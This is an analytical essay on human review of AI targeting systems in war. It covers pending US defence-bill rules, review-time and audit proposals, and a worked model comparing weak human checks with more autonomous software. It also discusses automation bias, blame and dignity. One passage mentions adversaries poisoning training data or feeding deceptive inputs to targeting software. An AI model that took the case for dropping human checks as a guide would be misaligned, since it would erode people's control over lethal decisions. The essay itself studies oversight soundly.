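The annual defence bill for 2027 contains the proposals that would do most to close the gap in US rules. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this would cover AI used to develop targets, choose weapons and recommend attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". The bill would still leave the Pentagon to write the guidelines, which could again require "appropriate" judgment without defining it.

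The Senate committee's version has more detail on how systems must work. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists requirements for human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of "target selection data and logic". The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would test whether the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The records would help an investigator see why a machine chose a target, but they might not show whether the reviewer opened the evidence.

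The full House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's text in mid-October, and Congress does not appear to have agreed on a final version by early December.

The 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, due in June 2027. Assessments of systems with at least 500 users a year are due by January 2028. By then, the Pentagon may have replaced the models in Maven several times.

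Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but worries that officials will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. That is a fair objection to rules based on how a particular model performs, but rules about the human check should go out of date more slowly because better software won't make people more attentive.

### Rules that an inspector could test

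A minimum review time is the easiest rule to state. If three people each had to spend at least 15 minutes on a target, the 20 reviewers in the hypothetical headquarters could handle 320 targets a day. That is close to the average pace of the US campaign in Iran, but less than a third of its first-day total. A force could still strike 1,000 targets on the first day if it had reviewed most of them beforehand.

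The military objection is that a mobile launcher may fire or drive away within those 15 minutes. Targets that move or pose an immediate threat would therefore need an exemption, with a named officer recording the reason each time. If officers started to mark warehouses as urgent, the records would show it. A minimum time also can't make reviewers pay attention, since they could leave the file open and answer email.

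A cap on nominations per reviewer gives people more freedom to spend time where it is needed. At 32 nominations in an eight-hour shift, the average is also 15 minutes, but an analyst could spend five minutes on a launcher in an open field and an hour on a building in a town. Commanders would object that if 100 launchers appear in one night, reviewers may have to exceed the cap or let some launchers fire. A force could keep reserve reviewers for such a night and allow a commander to lift the cap for a few hours. It would also have to define a nomination carefully, or software could present a compound of 30 buildings as one nomination.

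Mandatory vetting would keep any fixed site off the strike list until someone had confirmed its current use. It would have mattered most at Minab, where vetting was reportedly optional. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a 2016 manual on target development in which the Pentagon warned that a lack of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions".

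Commanders may have too few trained analysts to vet thousands of sites when a war starts, but analysts can do much of the work in peacetime. To recheck 10,000 sites every 90 days at half an hour each, a force would need about 56 hours of work a day, or five analysts on 12-hour shifts. Some sites would take much longer, especially without recent images. Vetting can become a formality, as in the Minab case, where reviewers repeatedly revalidated the old record. A better rule would require each review to use evidence newer than the last approval.

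Software can log review times and rejections automatically, so keeping these records would cause almost no delay. The Israeli army has not published such logs. One objection to keeping them is that a spy who obtained them could learn which sources an armed force trusts. Another is that reviewers who know someone is counting may open documents without reading them, or reject a few correct nominations to look careful. Restricting access to the logs would reduce the first risk. Planting errors in the documents would help with the second, because reviewers would have to read a document to catch the error.

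Of these rules, only independent audit could show how many wrong nominations reviewers approve in real operations. If auditors re-examined 300 approvals chosen at random and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one approval in 100 was wrong. An audit happens after the decision, so it doesn't delay strikes on fleeting targets. But it uses skilled people whom commanders want for current operations, and officers may fear that auditors will judge them with hindsight. Auditors would therefore have to record separately what was true and what the reviewer could have known. They would also need evidence from places the armed force may not control. Without it, they could wrongly conclude that there were no errors.

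A broader objection is that an enemy may accept no such limits. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that Western reforms make strategic sense only alongside international commitments that others can verify. Verification would be difficult for rules whose evidence is held on classified networks. But the legal duty to verify targets applies whatever the enemy does, and keeping logs and auditing old strikes slows an armed force little. The objection is stronger against time limits and caps, which could slow one side in a war where minutes matter.

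## Is a nominal human check worse than no check?

The human check can become nominal where no rule sets a standard for it. Some critics think a nominal check does more harm than good because it makes weak software look safe. Whether they are right depends on what would replace the check.

### Three comparisons

An armed force that dropped a nominal check could keep using the same software without a check, hold the software to a stricter standard, or stop using it. Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations, 50 of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 10 of those 50.

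| Arrangement | Wrong nominations | Caught by reviewers | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, weak check | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 5% error rate, no check | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1% error rate, no check | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% error rate, weak check | 10 | 2 | 8 |

With the same software, removing the check lets ten more wrong nominations through, so even a weak check is better than none. But software with a 1 per cent error rate does far better without a check than the weaker software does with one, and it would still do better at any error rate below 4 per cent.

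The last row, in which the force demands better software and keeps its reviewers, has the fewest wrong approvals. A force can do both, so if only errors count, a nominal check is worse than no check only when it leads the force to accept something it would otherwise have refused.

A nominal check could do net harm even if it lowers standards only slightly. If reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the check does net harm once the force accepts an error rate more than 1/(1 − c) times as high as it would have accepted without them. If they catch 20 per cent of errors, the threshold is 1.25 times, so accepting an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 4 would cancel the benefit. The threshold is 2.5 times if they catch 60 per cent, and if they catch none, any drop in standards does harm.

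Comparing the software with no such system is harder. Suppose staff working by hand would find only 200 targets in the same time and get 10 per cent of them wrong. They would approve 20 wrong targets, half as many as with the software and the weak check, although each target would be more than twice as likely to be wrong. If they continued until they had 1,000 targets, they would approve 100 wrong ones. The figures Shabibi compiled for Somalia can't show which case is more realistic, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time as the software arrived.

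### Does the check make weak software acceptable?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments do accept weaker systems when someone is there to check them. Green examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, mostly in civilian areas such as courts, policing and welfare. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide this oversight, and Green, like Kahn, thinks the policies give people "a false sense of security".

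In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a program's estimate of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, as long as they also used their own discretion. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, but a judge's discretion didn't improve either. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the estimate, but Green points out that a tool can't improve decisions if it never changes them.

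In another example, police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software made a mistaken match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. It is hard to imagine a police force letting software like that order arrests by itself, but the human check made it seem usable.

The US agency that runs Maven's image analysis says its models meet or exceed human performance, while Admiral Cooper assures the public that humans make the final decisions. Both statements could be true, but if the software recognises objects better than people do, a person looking at the same image adds less protection than Cooper's assurance suggests. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) says decision-support systems have spread partly because of a mistaken belief that authorising an attack makes someone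 able to assess properly whether it is lawful.

Green's cases show that agencies used weak algorithms with a human check, but not what they would have done without that check. They might have demanded better software, used none, or used the same software. The Israeli army accepted an error rate of about one in ten for Lavender's lists, and it stresses publicly that a person examines every target. That fits Green's argument, but it doesn't show that the army would have insisted on fewer errors if nobody had been checking.

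A nominal check could also weaken other safeguards. Suppose a team that updates old records would have prevented 15 of the 50 wrong nominations in the example. If the force disbands the team because reviewers will look at everything anyway, 40 wrong nominations get through, compared with 35 if it had kept the team and dismissed the reviewers. Developers may also become less careful. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes AI providers that disclaim responsibility for harm because their customers are supposed to keep a human in the loop.

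A person's name on a document can also make a machine's claim look better tested than it is. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (Straits Times, 2026) summarises a CNN report about a ship in the Middle East that US intelligence believed was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst who had used AI to prepare the intelligence report had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

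Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the source. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be too strong, because nobody has said publicly how the analyst used the AI. Someone did find the mistake, though it is not known who, and that is a point in favour of having people between a report and the use of force.

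### Who takes the blame?

A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the expense of the person nearest to it.

One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island. The operators misread what was happening and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, and the plant's managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. News coverage still blamed the operators. The presidential commission described systemic problems, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

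DiNapoli gives the example of the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy's first report blamed the crew for complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or introducing that system is known to have faced any consequences.

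Experiments suggest that people blame a human more when their teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about serious mistakes in bank lending, where it was unclear which member of a two-member team was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. They seem to have thought that the AI had less freedom to act differently.

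A reviewer with no real choice may feel less responsible for the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and everyone could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one action available felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while people with two felt about as responsible as people with six.

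People with a single action rejected it only 22 times in about 700 decisions. The action was correct in the first nine emergencies and rejecting it couldn't save the drone, so the low number of rejections doesn't show that they were careless. A target reviewer has a more meaningful choice in principle, because refusing a strike does prevent harm. But an officer like B., who could check only whether a voice was male, may feel much as the people with one action did.

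Neither set of experiments was about killing, but together they suggest that a nominal reviewer might feel little responsibility before a strike, when feeling responsible could make them more careful, and then receive much of the blame afterwards.

In targeting, though, it may be more common for nobody to take the blame. By September 2026, the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike on the school in Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. Journalists and Airwars identified him, and he is the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which officials acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting.

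A named person can still make accountability easier. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was close, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

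Ramos had the authority to hold fire and knew the evidence. A reviewer who approves a machine's target nomination after a few seconds is named as the approver, but hasn't made the kind of informed decision that made it fair to hold Ramos responsible.

Removing the reviewer wouldn't necessarily leave an accountability gap. Kahn argues that people remain responsible for what autonomous systems do, and that armed forces will write rules for accidents involving these systems, as they have for ships that run aground. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* for also holding engineers, buyers and senior leaders to account. He would distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, as military justice already does for soldiers.

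This would be fairer than blaming an analyst who had two minutes. But the *McCain* case shows that investigators can identify a design flaw without anyone being held responsible for it. An armed force that removed its reviewers could no longer use them as scapegoats, and would still have to decide to hold someone else responsible.

### What can a weak check still do?

In the worked example, reviewers with a catch rate of only 20 per cent prevent ten wrongful strikes. They may do better when the software makes the same mistake many times. Suppose an update makes it label every school bus as a launcher. If a reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each time, the reviewer has an 11 per cent chance of missing all of the first ten and a 1 per cent chance of missing all of the first twenty. Once the reviewer reports the fault, a commander can stop using the software.

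Some strikes might have gone ahead by then. The calculation also assumes that each look gives the reviewer a fresh chance to recognise an error, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise it the first time may not recognise it the tenth. B.'s check could never have revealed a wrongly listed man.

A person can also refuse. Keating gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computer reported that the United States had launched missiles. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false and didn't alert his superiors. But a nuclear attack was so unlikely, and the consequences of a mistake so terrible, that he had strong reasons to question the computer. An analyst looking at the 150th nomination of a shift has much less to prompt doubt.

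Someone who sees that a campaign is going wrong might also halt it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people can usually restrict a system or switch it off while they still control it. At present, whether they do so depends heavily on individual commanders. Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

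Even reviewers who catch no errors slow the software down. DiNapoli cites a list of nine roles that a human in the loop can play. One is to add friction, and correcting errors is only part of another. At two minutes per nomination, an analyst can approve at most 240 in an eight-hour shift. Without reviewers, software with a 1 per cent error rate might act on 5,000 nominations instead of 1,000, and about 50 wrong ones would get through, compared with 40 under the weak check. The delay also holds up correct nominations, which matters most when a launcher is about to fire.

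An armed force can strengthen a check later if it has kept the staff and procedures. After the Minab strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. An armed force with no reviewers could not run such a test, and might need years to train some.

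But a nominal check can also delay such improvements, because officials can point to it when anyone asks for more.

### Would commanders demand better software?

The strongest number in favour of removing the check is the 10 wrong approvals in the worked example, and it depends on commanders insisting on a 1 per cent error rate. Suppose that a force drops the weak check and has a probability p of adopting that standard. Otherwise, it keeps the same software. The expected number of wrong approvals is

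10p + 50(1 − p)

This is lower than 40 only if p is more than 25 per cent, so someone who thinks commanders would probably demand better software has a reason to drop a check this weak. But if the force could instead raise its reviewers' catch rate to 60 per cent, only 20 wrong nominations would get through, and p would have to be more than 75 per cent for dropping the check to be better.

A system with no human check might be held to a stricter standard. If Maven could order strikes by itself, it would probably have to meet Directive 3000.09's requirements for autonomous weapons. Commanders might also be more cautious if they couldn't point to a person's approval after a mistake.

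Most of the recent evidence points the other way. Steven Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use targeting systems to generate as many potential targets as possible. Hegseth's "speed wins" memo and the proposed cut to the operational testing office fit this pattern. In late September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

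Fear of a faster enemy could also lead commanders to drop the check. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* raises the concern about enemies that remove human approval, but only for certain decisions in which speed is becoming decisive. Commanders who drop the check for this reason want to act sooner, so they have little incentive to wait for a long series of tests.

A force could also appear to meet a strict standard by testing for only some kinds of error. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors in the example are wrong labels and 30 are outdated records. If developers cut the labelling errors to 10, or 1 per cent of nominations, the software would pass a test of how well it labels images. But 40 wrong nominations would still go forward, as many as with the weaker software and the weak check. To prevent this, the test would have to count every kind of wrong nomination,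 and testers would need to find out what each building was actually used for.

Test results may not hold up in war either. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, warns that an enemy can exploit a force's reliance on autonomy by corrupting training data or feeding deceptive inputs to the software. A detector with an error rate of 1 per cent on a test range could have a much higher one once the enemy has learned what it looks for. The group also says that human oversight of autonomous weapons turns into rubber-stamping in realistic conditions.

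### Do the ironies favour full autonomy?

Bad human checks justify letting a reliable machine decide alone only if the machine is good enough by itself and nobody can improve the check, slow the pace or stop using the software for the hardest targets.

Green is very sceptical of human oversight but rejects the conclusion. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to show in writing that it suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. Without that evidence, Green argues, they shouldn't use the algorithm. Secrecy would make public approval difficult for targeting software, but a legislature or an independent office with access to classified records could play a similar role.

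Santoro makes a better case for removing last-minute approval. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. They have to weigh the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing an innocent driver. Santoro argues that leaders should decide how to weigh those risks when they design the system, instead of leaving the decision to whichever tired soldier is watching. If the soldier can use clues such as timing and movement, developers can in principle build them into a model.

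Santoro answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model by arguing that a person under stress is unlikely to handle a new situation better. This is a fair point when both must act immediately on the same information. But a reviewer can often find out more before acting on a doubtful judgement, by waiting, calling someone who knows the town or sending a drone. Santoro's criticism applies mainly to an operator who has very little time and no more information than the system, so it fits the review of a moving van better than the review of a school.

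Software could also follow a rule to wait for more evidence, and fatigue would never keep it from doing so. This would work well for uncertainties that the software can detect. At Minab, the record simply listed the site as military, so a fully autonomous system that relied on it would probably have struck the school too. Many errors of this kind, such as mistakes about a building's status or what people are doing, remain even when perception improves.

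Ramos argues that such errors require human judgement. A child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to use the surroundings to work out which. But Ramos also made a disastrous mistake despite having good information and experienced troops, and thinks an AI that flagged contradictions might have helped. At Minab, human reviewers repeatedly approved the school. These cases show that autonomy wouldn't solve the problem of context, but not that people reliably would. A reviewer has an advantage only when they have the time and means to look beyond the machine's evidence.

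Santoro would keep people as monitors who watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as an unusual pattern of strikes. That may be easier than checking every target. But Bainbridge's control-room operator has the same job of watching a reliable system and stepping in when it fails, so the ironies of automation would also affect Santoro's monitors. Each failure they missed could involve many strikes.

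The argument for autonomy is much stronger where a human check adds almost nothing and delay is deadly. The US Army's C-RAM guns shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator authorises the gun to fire, but has so little time that some critics say no human is really in the loop. The gun's targets are about to hit people, and there is little doubt that they are hostile. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. Success there is weak evidence that they would work in a town, where the software might have to tell a barracks from a clinic.

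### Does it matter that a person decides?

Arguments for human control usually concern safety, precision, responsibility and dignity, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website. Counting wrongful strikes can help to settle the arguments about safety and precision, but not the claim that a human decision to kill matters regardless of the results.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separates two versions of this claim. The first is that it is wrong to reduce people to objects of calculation. The second is that a decision affecting someone's fundamental rights must come from human deliberation for which a person is accountable. Both apply to the deaths of enemy fighters as well as civilians, so a machine that never misidentified anyone could still be open to these objections.

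The opposing view is that it is wrong to hold machines back if they would kill fewer innocent people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents this as a basic disagreement about ethics that better data may not resolve. In the worked example, a force that kept the weak check instead of adopting the stricter software would make 30 more wrongful strikes. Someone who values human decisions for their own sake has to justify the deaths from those strikes. They could answer that the example is unrealistic, or that the force should both keep human decisions and demand better software.

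Even if the claim about dignity is right, it gives little support to a nominal check. Peter Asaro, a philosopher whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. An officer who listens for 20 seconds to the voice of a man on a machine-produced list does not meet that standard, and nobody has considered whether the man should die.
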